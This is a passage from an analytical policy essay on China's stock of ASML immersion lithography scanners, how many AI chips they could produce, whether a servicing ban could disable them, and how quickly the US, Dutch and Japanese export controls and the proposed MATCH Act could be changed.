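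Some layers need three or four exposures. Fabs can also double the number of lines without a second exposure. They deposit a thin film on both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two narrower ones. This saves scanner time but needs more deposition and etching, and usually extra exposures to cut the lines to length.

The exposures must line up. The NXT:1980i, the model Chinese fabs own most of, has an overlay accuracy of 2.5 nanometres, according to Tom's Hardware, so a second exposure may land that far from where it should. If lines and gaps are both 20 nanometres wide, an error of that size narrows one gap to 17.5 nanometres and widens the next to 22.5. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the overlay of ASML's NXT:2100i, released in 2022, at 1.5 nanometres.

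Errors also accumulate. If every pass spoils 1% of the dies, 12 passes leave 89% intact and 36 leave 70%. Industry insiders put the yield of advanced chips made this way at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to a December 2026 article in the Hindustan Times. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates in its April 2026 report *The Lithography Loophole* that Chinese fabs need one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC, which prints its finest layers with EUV. The report also cites an estimate that SMIC's next process, at 5 nanometres, costs 40–50% more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20%.

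TSMC had already made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV when SMIC began selling chips made that way in 2022. Intel also tried to avoid EUV, by exposing some layers four times, but according to Stratechery it then failed for years to ship the equivalent chips. SMIC can sustain the method more easily because it has customers and a government willing to pay for poor yields. TrendForce (2025) writes that the cost and yield problems of multi-patterning become increasingly difficult to bear below 7 nanometres, and an analyst at the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

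### How China's stock of scanners grew

Chinese fabs bought most of their immersion scanners after the controls began. The Hindustan Times reports that they now have more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. This fits the CTS estimates that they bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion. Lianhe Zaobao's *美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备* (2026) reports these estimates in the most detail. Subtracting both years' purchases from the total of 343 leaves at most 164 for the twelve years before.

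China's share of ASML's system sales jumped from 24% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023).

| Period | China's share of ASML's system sales | China's share of ASML's immersion scanners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 15% | 26% | Hindustan Times; Lianhe Zaobao |
| Second quarter of 2023 | 24% | – | Tom's Hardware |
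| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | – | Tom's Hardware |
| 2024 | 41% | About 70% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | 33% | About 68% | Tom's Hardware |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | – | Tom's Hardware |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | – | Tom's Hardware |

China's share of sales fell by eight percentage points between 2024 and 2025, but on the CTS figures Chinese fabs bought almost the same number of immersion scanners in both years. Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody can reconstruct these figures from ASML's published data, but the House Select Committee on the CCP, which obtained information from ASML, confirms that most of the company's immersion scanners went to China in 2024.

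Some of this was buying ahead of new rules. The Dutch government began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and newer models in September 2023. That November, ASML's China president said the products it would be unable to ship in 2024 made up only 10–15% of its China sales, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Chinese fabs turned to the slightly older NXT:1980i. The Dutch extended the licence requirement to that model in September 2024 but continued to approve exports case by case, and purchases hardly changed in 2025.

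Chinese fabs were also stocking up on American and Japanese machines. The House committee found that China spent $38 billion with the five leading toolmakers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Five weeks before the American rules of December 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) said that sales had "exploded in anticipation of gaps being closed". Sales also rose for other reasons. ASML said some of its deliveries to China were orders delayed by an earlier supply shortage, and Chinese fabs were expanding their production of ordinary chips.

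Published counts of the installed base differ mostly because they include different machines. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, of which 129 were immersion scanners, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The rest were "dry" machines, which can't print the finest layers. Several articles, including IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), give the immersion count as a count of all DUV machines. The headline of the 2023 Tom's Hardware article is wrong for a different reason. The 600 machines were ASML's planned yearly capacity for the whole world, and a mistranslation placed them in China.

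| Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 343, from 2012 to early 2026 | ASML immersion scanners bought by Chinese-owned fabs, with no deduction for machines since scrapped or re-exported | Tom's Hardware; Lianhe Zaobao |
| At least 340, December 2026 | "DUV machines", almost certainly immersion only | Hindustan Times |
| About 350, November 2026 | Immersion scanners in operation | @lithos_graphein |
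| More than 300, October 2026 | "DUV machines", almost certainly immersion only | IO+ |
| 1,400, November 2023 | All ASML lithography machines in China, plus its measuring machines | TMTPost |

About 270 of the 343 are NXT:1980i scanners, 28 are newer and 45 are older. Both news reports count 28 newer machines, but Tom's Hardware lists them as 22 of the NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i, while Lianhe Zaobao lists them as the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

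A buyer's declared use for a scanner is weak evidence of what it will later print. Ball (2025) told Congress that Chinese firms stockpile NXT:1980i machines sold for older chips or divert them to advanced production lines. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC fabs joined by an overhead track that can carry wafers between them. One makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List, while the other is allowed to import equipment because it officially makes only older chips. The track would make sharing machines easy to do and hard to detect from outside, though it doesn't prove that the fabs share them. According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese fabs are also upgrading older scanners to make them faster and more accurate.

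### The output of one scanner

If everything else a fab needs is plentiful, one scanner limits yearly output to:

AI chips = wafers per hour × 8,760 × uptime ÷ immersion exposures per wafer × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per AI chip

The American Enterprise Institute puts the speed of the NXT:1980 series at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. At 275, a scanner running every hour of the year would make 2.4 million exposures. In practice, scanners stop for repairs, wait for wafers, print test patterns and often run below their rated speed. Uptime here accounts for all of these losses, and its values are assumptions because Chinese fabs don't publish theirs.

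The number of immersion exposures per wafer is the most uncertain of the other inputs. The institute says a 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen critical layers need two to four exposures each. Twelve layers need 24 exposures at two each, or 36 at three each. The low case assumes all 80 steps use immersion scanners, although fabs can print the coarser layers on dry machines.

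Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processor dies, each about 665 square millimetres by common estimates. About 80 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. About 60 fit if each die is 26 by 33 millimetres, the largest a scanner can print in one exposure.

A yield of 40% is consistent with an estimate by SemiAnalysis, cited by Tom's Hardware, that SMIC's 7-nanometre process has about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. If defects fall at random, the share of 665-square-millimetre dies with no defects is *e* to the power of −0.14 × 6.65, or 39%. The low case uses a deliberately pessimistic figure, the 20% yield estimated for SMIC's 5-nanometre process.

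| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 275 | 275 | 330 |
| Uptime | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 80 | 36 | 24 |
| Finished wafers a year | 18,000 | 54,000 | 108,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Yield | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Dies per AI chip | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **AI chips a year** | **108,000** | **860,000** | **1.7 million** |

CTS estimates, according to Lianhe Zaobao, that one NXT:1980i could support more than 100,000 Ascend 910C-equivalent chips a year in a fab with enough other equipment. That is close to the low case. CTS may have allowed for the HBM that each chip needs, since the same scanners can also print memory, whereas the table covers only processor dies.

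Even in the low case, a scanner and the machines it needs produce more computing power in a year than the same money would have bought in H200s. A scanner of this type costs $60–80 million, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with Nick Brown, who co-wrote the CTS report. At the mainland server prices of late 2025, $70 million would have bought fewer than 1,900 H200s. But a scanner is of little use without other machines. Lithography makes up nearly a quarter of global spending on chipmaking equipment, according to Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, so a fab with a $70 million scanner needs roughly $210 million of other equipment. The whole $280 million would have bought about 7,500 H200s. In the low case, the fab makes 108,000 Ascend 910Cs every year, or about 14 for each of those H200s, and an H200 is better than a 910C by less than a factor of 14.

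### Why Huawei makes far fewer chips

The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's reported shipments of Ascend chips in 2025 at 800,000, but the newspaper article it cites is from April 2025, so the number must have been a forecast. Printing the dies for that many chips would take one scanner in the central case and eight in the low case. SMIC made only a minority of the dies, because most came from a stock that TSMC had produced before it stopped supplying Huawei. Patel and colleagues report that by October 2024 SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's previous AI chip, the Ascend 910B. That is comparable to a year's work for one scanner in the central case, and Chinese fabs own about 270 scanners of one model alone, the NXT:1980i.

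Scanners can't have limited Huawei's output unless the estimates above are wrong by a very large factor. Other machines were one limit. Zafar, citing CSIS in *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, reports that SMIC overcame a key bottleneck in its 7-nanometre production by acquiring American deposition and other tools. Brown also told ChinaTalk that shortages of etching and deposition machines constrain China now, and that he expects China to replace those machines first and lithography machines last. The American Enterprise Institute also counts HBM and packaging among China's main bottlenecks.

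The scanners are also needed for many other chips. The Hindustan Times points out that China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and needs immersion scanners for them. SMIC also uses its 7-nanometre process for Huawei's phone processors. Memory makers compete for the same machines. CNA's *China’s home-grown DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* reports that in March 2026 the province of Anhui, home to the memory maker CXMT, imported $226 million of chipmaking equipment, with 57% of that spent on lithography, roughly the price of two immersion scanners.

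The American Enterprise Institute attributes to China 70% of the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024, and estimates that these 90 or so machines could sustain "several million" 7-nanometre-class wafers. That is reasonable for the scanners alone. With the inputs above, 90 scanners could process 1.6 million wafers a year in the low case, 4.8 million in the central case and 9.8 million in the high case. But like the figures for one scanner, the estimate leaves out other limits on production. The 4.8 million wafers would hold enough working dies for 77 million AI chips, nearly a hundred times Huawei's reported shipments, and no Chinese fab has the other machines, or the memory, to make anything close to that.

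The institute also says the fleet will "almost certainly" be able to print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants in 2026. That is a very safe prediction, since printing them would take between one and eight scanners. The prediction also weakens the institute's case for acting urgently against new sales. If the scanners already in China can meet Huawei's target many times over, refusing to sell more won't stop Huawei from reaching it. Only the institute's third proposal, to cut off servicing, would affect those machines.

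New scanners matter more over a longer period. Brown supports a ban, arguing that China's existing scanners could support AI chip production of no more than about a tenth of America's through 2035, even if China used them for nothing else, while buying 90 a year for another decade might bring it close to parity. But if one scanner's output is nearer to the central case than to CTS's 100,000, even after allowing for memory, China already has enough scanners to go well beyond a tenth, and a ban on new ones would protect less of the American lead than Brown expects.

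## Can machines already in Chinese fabs be made to stop?

A ban on servicing might stop the immersion scanners already in China, which a ban on new sales does not affect. Several analysts in Washington think a servicing ban would cripple China's advanced fabs within about a year. If they are right, a machine sale is much easier to undo than the machine's long working life suggests.

### What a machine needs

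An immersion scanner gets its pulses of deep ultraviolet light from an excimer laser, which sends electric discharges through a gas mixture. The laser wears out, and an engineer has to replace it. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the replacement usually comes from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton of Japan. The light then passes through a set of lenses. McGuire (2025) told Congress in *Protecting the Foundation* that a bacterium-sized flaw in these lenses would ruin the image. Below the lenses, two stages carry wafers at high speed, and the scanner has to keep them aligned to within a few nanometres.

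Wear, heat and vibration push these parts out of line, so engineers regularly measure the errors and correct them. Much of the correction happens in software. Graphien, in *Lithography* (2024), says that software drove many of the improvements in the overlay of ASML's scanners. (Graphien is a pseudonym, and its owner seems to be the engineer who also writes as @lithos_graphein.)

The gases and plasmas inside etching and deposition machines attack the chamber or leave deposits on it, so fabs have to keep cleaning and replacing parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron therefore keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs, ChinaTalk reports. ASML's finance chief confirmed in July 2024 that some of the company's staff were still in Chinese fabs, according to TrendForce.

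### Who may still provide it

American firms may no longer provide any of this to advanced Chinese fabs without a licence. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, says the October 2022 rule on US persons caused all of them to halt on-site and remote maintenance there. The halt affected Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and covered every machine in such a fab, however old.

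ASML and Tokyo Electron may still service machines in the same fabs, including those of SMIC and Huawei, because their governments largely don't restrict it. ASML can do basic maintenance but not upgrades that would materially improve a scanner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*. Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt* reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said in April 2024 that the company could service a limited number of systems only if it used no American content. That could make light sources harder to service, because their supplier, Cymer, is based in California.

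The Netherlands came close to a stricter policy in 2024. Bits&Chips relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best immersion scanners in China when they expired at the end of the year. Graphien pointed out that Dutch licences cover goods but not technical services, so a lapse would have stopped shipments of parts but not necessarily work by engineers. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described ASML as actively servicing machines in China.

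The Dutch and Japanese governments have a security argument for keeping Dutch and Japanese engineers in Chinese fabs. Paul Triolo, whose firm advises semiconductor companies among others, said in The Wire China in 2025 that both governments fear losing control of the machines, because Chinese engineers with unfettered access could reverse-engineer parts of them. Toolmakers with staff in a fab also learn what their customers need. Beijing had made clear that it would retaliate heavily against a servicing ban.

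A servicing ban could also reduce ASML's revenue, but published estimates of the loss differ. ASML's finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). On 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion, that is more than €4.5 billion. An earlier IO+ article put the service revenue at stake at only $1–1.5 billion. The larger estimate presumably includes machines that ASML would no longer sell.

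### Would the scanners stop within a year?

Predictions differ on what would happen if servicing were cut off. CNAS says a cut-off would "significantly degrade" China's immersion scanners in a year. Unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk go further, saying the machines would be inoperable by then and would never run again. IO+ says yields would decline within 12 to 18 months. McGuire thinks China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML, but he doesn't say how long it could try.

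A fab with degraded machines still makes chips, so these forecasts are very different. The evidence for any of them is thin. CNAS relies on one unnamed expert, who said that ASML's machines need maintenance from the company about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute gives the same interval and concludes that, with servicing, China's scanners could run indefinitely. But ASML services machines that often to keep them at their best, so the interval doesn't show how long they would run if ASML stopped.

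Graphien expected a slower decline. Immersion scanners can often run for months without maintenance, and for much longer before they need a spare part. In 2024, when the Dutch licences seemed about to lapse, Graphien expected the affected scanners to work "well into 2025 and perhaps beyond", but thought each would eventually become useless without parts. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that they might be inoperable by 2025. ASML went on servicing machines in China, so neither forecast was properly tested.

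A lack of servicing would probably affect advanced chips first. If neglect doubled a scanner's overlay error from 2.5 nanometres to 5, gaps meant to be 20 nanometres wide would come out at 15 and 25, and far more dies would fail. The same scanner could still print 28-nanometre chips, whose features are coarser. VietTimes adds that multi-patterning works the machines harder, which makes regular inspection and new parts more important. A servicing ban could thus leave scanners able to make car chips but not AI chips well before it stopped them altogether. That would achieve most of what a government concerned mainly with AI wanted.

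### Engineers, spare parts and copies

ChinaTalk's main reply to the one-year claim is that the people who fix the machines would stay. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire their field engineers for China locally, and subcontractors do some of the work. If the foreign companies left, Chinese fabs could hire the same people at higher salaries. The argument is good for routine repairs, and ChinaTalk spoke to people in the industry about how servicing works. It is weaker for the specialised jobs that ASML sends engineers from abroad to do. Local engineers who changed employer would also lose access to ASML's software updates and parts.

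CNAS adds that China has a limited number of first-rate lithography engineers, so those who maintain old scanners can't also develop new ones. This matters less if the two jobs need different people, which they may, since someone who can replace a laser can't necessarily design one.

Parts seem likely to be the bigger problem, though Chinese fabs already get some from sources other than ASML. Tom's Hardware, summarising a Financial Times investigation, describes them buying stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems on secondary markets. Some of these parts came from machines that dealers had taken apart outside China. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed the parts. This is the best evidence that parts would still reach the fabs under a ban. But the fabs were improving machines that ASML was still allowed to maintain, which is easier than keeping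 a whole fleet running without ASML.

ChinaTalk suggests that RSLaser, a Beijing company, might replace Cymer and Gigaphoton as a supplier of light sources, but it doesn't show that RSLaser has kept an ASML scanner working at 7 nanometres for any length of time. It is also unclear whether Cymer and Gigaphoton would have to stop deliveries if ASML did. ChinaTalk says that nobody knows what would happen to the supply of parts.

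Lenses and wafer stages look hardest to replace. CNAS describes optical systems as a chokepoint that Germany controls. Asia Times cites a Chinese columnist who lists the twin wafer stages among the main obstacles to copying a scanner, because they move with sub-nanometre accuracy and depend on factory calibration. Chinese fabs could strip some of their scanners for these parts to keep the rest running, but they would still have to match each used lens or stage to its new machine.

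Etching and deposition parts are a lesser worry for China because, in ChinaTalk's judgement, its own firms make machines at or near the level that advanced chips need. Inspection equipment is harder to replace. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, found that Chinese firms had made very little progress on it beyond simple tasks. KLA, which makes inspection equipment, uses data from its customers' advanced fabs to make its machines more precise, so a competitor without such customers tends to fall further behind.

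Abandoned scanners might also help China build its own. The engineer behind the Graphien pseudonym told the Hindustan Times that if servicing were banned, the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. Aishengna is a state-owned company leading an effort to mass-produce immersion scanners, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The engineer also expects unserviced scanners to become useless eventually, but a scanner can still be worth studying after it stops printing well.

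China can take a scanner apart without waiting for a ban, however, and it may already have tried. In October 2025 TrendForce relayed a claim that Chinese engineers had damaged an older ASML machine while dismantling it. The claim comes from unnamed sources in *The National Interest*, an American magazine, and nobody has confirmed it. If true, it suggests that copying a scanner is difficult even with one to study. A ban would still make attempts less risky, because a fab that opens up a scanner now risks its relationship with ASML, and after a ban it would have much less to lose.

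### Fujian Jinhua and YMTC

The nearest thing to a test of any of this is what happened when American firms withdrew from two Chinese memory makers.

Fujian Jinhua was about to begin full-scale production of DRAM, computers' working memory, at a $6 billion plant, according to South China Morning Post's *The chip maker caught in US assault on China’s tech ambitions*. The company had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 wafers a month. The US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd (Jinhua) to the Entity List* (2018) took effect on 30 October 2018. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that Applied Materials staff packed up and left on the day Washington announced the ban, and that KLA and Lam recalled their engineers.

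Jinhua also lost its partner, the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC, which had been developing the memory technology. UMC dissolved its team, and more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent went home, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban*. Jinhua expected to stop production by March 2019 because it was running out of imported materials. Later that year, analysts quoted in Semiconductor Digest described the plant as partly idle. In November 2022, Lu's *Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei's engineers were helping to restart the plant to make logic chips instead of memory.

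McGuire cites Jinhua, which he says "nearly went out of business", as a sign of how powerful equipment controls are. The controls certainly hurt Jinhua badly, but it ran short of materials and lost its technology partner within five months, before many machines were likely to have failed from neglect. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a scanner runs without servicing. If anything, Huawei's decision to refit the plant suggests that at least some of the equipment was still usable after four years.

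YMTC, which makes NAND flash (the memory that stores files when the power is off), is a better comparison because it was already producing in volume. In October 2022 KLA and Lam stopped selling to it and servicing its machines. This threw into doubt its plans for a new 232-layer memory, which would fit more storage on each chip by stacking more layers of memory cells. YMTC was exposed because, by Fuller's figures, Lam had supplied 46% of its etching equipment in 2021 and Applied Materials another 11%, compared with about 21% from three Chinese firms combined.

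Even so, YMTC recovered within a few years. In January 2025 TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart to study them, reported finding a newer YMTC memory chip with about 270 working layers in a consumer drive. That was 27 months after the cut-off, and YMTC must have been making the chip for some time by then. By November 2026, according to IO+, YMTC and the DRAM maker CXMT had each stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion.

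It is less clear whose tools made this possible. YMTC still had the American machines it had bought earlier, and Dutch and Japanese firms could keep servicing theirs. YMTC had also been trying to replace American equipment since 2019. AMEC, one of its Chinese suppliers, claimed in September 2023 that, once tests were complete, it could supply 90% of the etching equipment YMTC needed. The claim came from a marketing presentation, but it fits what happened afterwards. McGuire lists YMTC among the thirty largest customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker from 2022 to 2024, though that includes purchases made before October 2022.

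SMIC's most advanced fab has had no American servicing since October 2022 either. McGuire says it has still expanded its capacity and improved its yields, with help from allied firms. So four years without official support for its American etching, deposition and inspection machines have not been enough to idle the fab. Neither YMTC nor SMIC has faced a ban that included ASML, which would be much harder to withstand because nobody in China can readily take over ASML's lithography work.

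### Switching machines off from a distance

The argument about spare parts would hardly matter if ASML could turn its machines off. Bloomberg reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could do so if China invaded Taiwan. But the report concerned EUV machines, above all those at TSMC, which would be turned off to make them useless to an invader. ASML has sold no EUV machines to China, so the report is not evidence that it could turn off the immersion scanners in Chinese fabs.

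Graphien has described a milder measure, meant to keep the newer scanners running. If the Dutch stopped licensing parts for them, ASML could send a remote software update that worsened their overlay to 2.5 nanometres, the legal limit at the time. ASML could then argue for continuing to support them, and could restore their performance if the rules changed or a fab sold one abroad. This was Graphien's own suggestion, not an announcement by ASML. It would affect only a few machines, because the NXT:1980i, which makes up most of China's stock, is already at that limit.

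A Chinese fab that expected a hostile update could block it by disconnecting its scanners. Software locks may not last either. According to the American Enterprise Institute, in December 2024 BIS restricted software that could unlock DUV machines for multi-patterning, and Chinese engineers have reportedly kept writing their own. Remote action is too unreliable to count on, though it might make a servicing ban take effect sooner at fabs that had taken no precautions.

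### How much of a sale a servicing ban would undo

Nobody has published a failure rate for scanners without ASML's support, so any estimate requires an assumption. Suppose that a ban took a fixed share of China's 343 immersion scanners out of advanced production each year, and that each scanner would otherwise have worked for ten more years.

| Share of scanners lost each year | Left after one year | Left after three years | Left after five years | Time until fewer than eight are left | Average working time left per scanner |
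|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 274 | 176 | 112 | 17 years | 4.0 years |
| 50% | 172 | 43 | 11 | 5.4 years | 1.4 years |
| 80% | 69 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 years | 0.6 years |

If half the remaining scanners stopped working each year, the average scanner would last another 1.4 years instead of ten, so the ban would cancel about 86% of the fleet's remaining output. Even in the slow case, it would cancel 60%. In this sense, a servicing ban can undo most of a machine sale if it comes early. A ban that comes five years after delivery can't undo the five years of chips the fab has already made.

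A ban looks much less effective if the goal is to stop production of Huawei's AI chips altogether. By the earlier estimates, one to eight scanners could print the 1.6 million dies Huawei wants for 2026. A ban would have to disable about 98% of the fleet to leave fewer than eight scanners within a year. If the fleet shrank by 50% a year, reaching that point would take more than five years, by which time China might have its own scanners.

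This probably overstates how easily China could cope. Beijing would have to take scanners away from memory and car chip production, and the scanners that still worked might be too inaccurate for the finest layers. Moving a scanner to another fab is also difficult. ASML sells relocation as a service, with its own engineers, procedures and rented tooling. But if a ban covered only certain companies, ASML would still service scanners elsewhere in China, and parts could reach SMIC from there.

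A ban joined by the Netherlands and Japan would probably end official support within days, hurt advanced yields within a year or two, and take several years to shrink production drastically. A complete stop within one year looks unlikely. The ban would also be hard to use twice. If governments let ASML back in after a year, its engineers could probably repair a neglected scanner, but not one that Aishengna had taken apart, and Chinese fabs would have spent that year learning to manage without ASML's help.

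## Who can lift or restore each control, and how quickly?

The United States can change most of its controls on AI chips alone, but to change what a Chinese fab can buy, it often also needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to act, or must override them. For example, a servicing ban would work only if ASML and Tokyo Electron complied, and both companies answer first to their own governments.

### One government or three

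Washington can control AI chip exports because Nvidia and AMD are American companies and the foreign direct product rule covers what TSMC makes for them. BIS can therefore approve sales to China without another government's consent. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). None had shipped by then, so approval was faster than delivery.

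The United States, the Netherlands and Japan each control exports of chipmaking equipment. After BIS issued its October 2022 rule, the Biden administration spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to follow. The Japanese rules took effect on 23 July 2023 and the Dutch ones on 1 September, almost eleven months after the American ones.

The law caused little of this delay. EU law allows a member state to control exports on grounds of public security even if they are not on the common EU list, and the Dutch trade minister can do so by regulation, without an act of parliament. When the Netherlands extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1980i, it announced the change on 6 September 2024 and applied it the next day. The Dutch government can also withdraw a licence. ASML disclosed on 1 January 2024 that the government had partly revoked a licence for newer immersion scanners, which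 affected a few Chinese customers. Once the Dutch government decides to stop a sale, it can act about as fast as BIS, but persuading it takes months.

Dutch consent would be needed both to lift the controls on scanners and to restore them, but this requirement slows restoring more than lifting. The Dutch would probably agree to lifting more readily, since ASML wants to sell and the Dutch government tightened its rules largely under American pressure. If a later US administration wanted the controls back, it would have to persuade the Dutch again, and by then ASML would have more sales to lose.

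BIS could, however, let the American toolmakers Applied Materials, Lam and KLA resume sales to advanced Chinese fabs, and stop them again, without allied consent. Shortages of etching and deposition machines currently seem to constrain China's AI chip production more than shortages of scanners do, so the United States alone could greatly increase or reduce that production.

The United States also has a legal way around a Dutch or Japanese refusal. BIS could end the exemption it gave both countries in December 2024 and require an American licence for their machines under the foreign direct product rule, almost as quickly as it sent its 2022 letter to Nvidia. According to ChinaTalk, if ASML defied the requirement, Washington could fine it, seize assets or cut it off from American technology. That technology includes ASML's light sources, which come from California. But the Netherlands and Japan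 would see this as coercion, and Washington has so far preferred slow negotiation.

### Four cases from further up the chain

Controls early in the supply chain can be lifted within weeks, as the 2025 restriction on chip design software shows. This software comes even earlier in the chain than chipmaking machines, because engineers need it to lay out a chip before any fab can make one. In late May 2025 BIS told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which dominate the market, that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement on 2 July, and the companies began restoring access. The United States could easily apply its law to all three suppliers, and it was using the restriction as leverage in trade talks.

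BIS suspended the affiliates rule after only six weeks. The rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extended the Entity List to any company at least 50% owned by listed organisations. Until then, a listed chipmaker could often buy through a subsidiary that BIS had not listed. The suspension began on 10 November, after President Trump met President Xi in South Korea. The rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted again.

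BIS treated foreign-owned fabs in China differently. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory there, and TSMC makes older logic chips in Nanjing. All three had standing permission to import American equipment without applying for a licence each time. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this permission from Samsung and SK Hynix at the end of the year, and TSMC's also ended then. BIS said it intended to license what the existing fabs needed to keep running, but not expansions or upgrades. It then gave the companies annual licences for 2026.

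The fabs kept operating, but Washington can now restrict them more easily. It can let an annual licence expire, whereas revoking a standing permission takes a decision and, in this case, came with four months' notice. The companies have to plan multi-billion-dollar factories around twelve-month licences, which gives them a reason to invest elsewhere even if BIS renews every one.

In 2026 BIS also used letters to halt shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. It can withdraw such letters as easily as it withdrew those to the software companies. But a letter to an American toolmaker does not bind its foreign rivals, which can take the orders if their governments allow it.

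BIS acted alone in all four cases, and where it reversed itself, the reversal took only weeks. This suggests that the speed of a legal change depends on how many governments have to agree, and hardly at all on how early in the supply chain the product comes. The cases are weaker evidence about practical effects. Chinese designers still have the software they had already installed during a six-week break in sales, but six weeks of unrestricted scanner sales could give Chinese fabs machines that work for another ten or twenty years.

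### How rare earths raise the price

If the United States tightens a control, China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for cars, weapons and factory machinery. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Some carmakers ran short within weeks. Washington imposed the restriction on design software partly in response, and lifted it in a deal under which China was to approve rare-earth exports faster.

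The affiliates rule set off a larger round of retaliation. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the rule took effect, Beijing announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over some foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese material, in effect copying the foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened a further 100% tariff. Under the November truce, China suspended its new measures for a year, as BIS did with the affiliates rule, but China kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April.

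BIS could still legally restore the affiliates rule, but doing so now risks losing supplies that American factories need. The same risk applies to other controls that Beijing considers important. When senators planned to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). The statement did not mention rare earths, but after 2025 the threat to their supply was already clear.

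This threat of retaliation probably matters more for machine controls than for chip controls. In late 2026 Beijing was holding back imports of the H200, so it had little reason to punish Washington for stopping sales. But it does want foreign chipmaking machines, which its fabs can't yet replace. It can also pressure the Netherlands and Japan separately.

The Dutch have already faced Chinese retaliation. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packages simple chips for much of the car industry, and European carmakers warned of stoppages. The Netherlands suspended its order on 19 November. Although the dispute was not about export controls on machines, any Dutch minister considering a ban on servicing ASML's scanners will remember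 how quickly China retaliated.

### The MATCH Act, clause by clause

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (US Senate, 2026, original text) would change who decides on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced it in April 2026. It would limit the Dutch and Japanese governments at least as much as the US Commerce Department, though Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* presents it as a limit on Commerce.

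Within 60 days of enactment, the Commerce and State departments must list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" can't make for themselves. A machine qualifies unless those countries already produce one of comparable quality in volumes that would meet 75% of their own demand. Officials have no discretion to leave out any immersion DUV machines, certain etching and deposition tools, or anything that already needs a licence. They apply the test to conditions on the day of enactment, so a later Chinese breakthrough would not take a machine off the list.

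The bill sets "countrywide controls" on listed equipment, which means a licence requirement with a policy of denial for any destination in China. The only exception is for fabs that existed at enactment, such as Samsung's, and it applies only as long as they remain foreign-owned.

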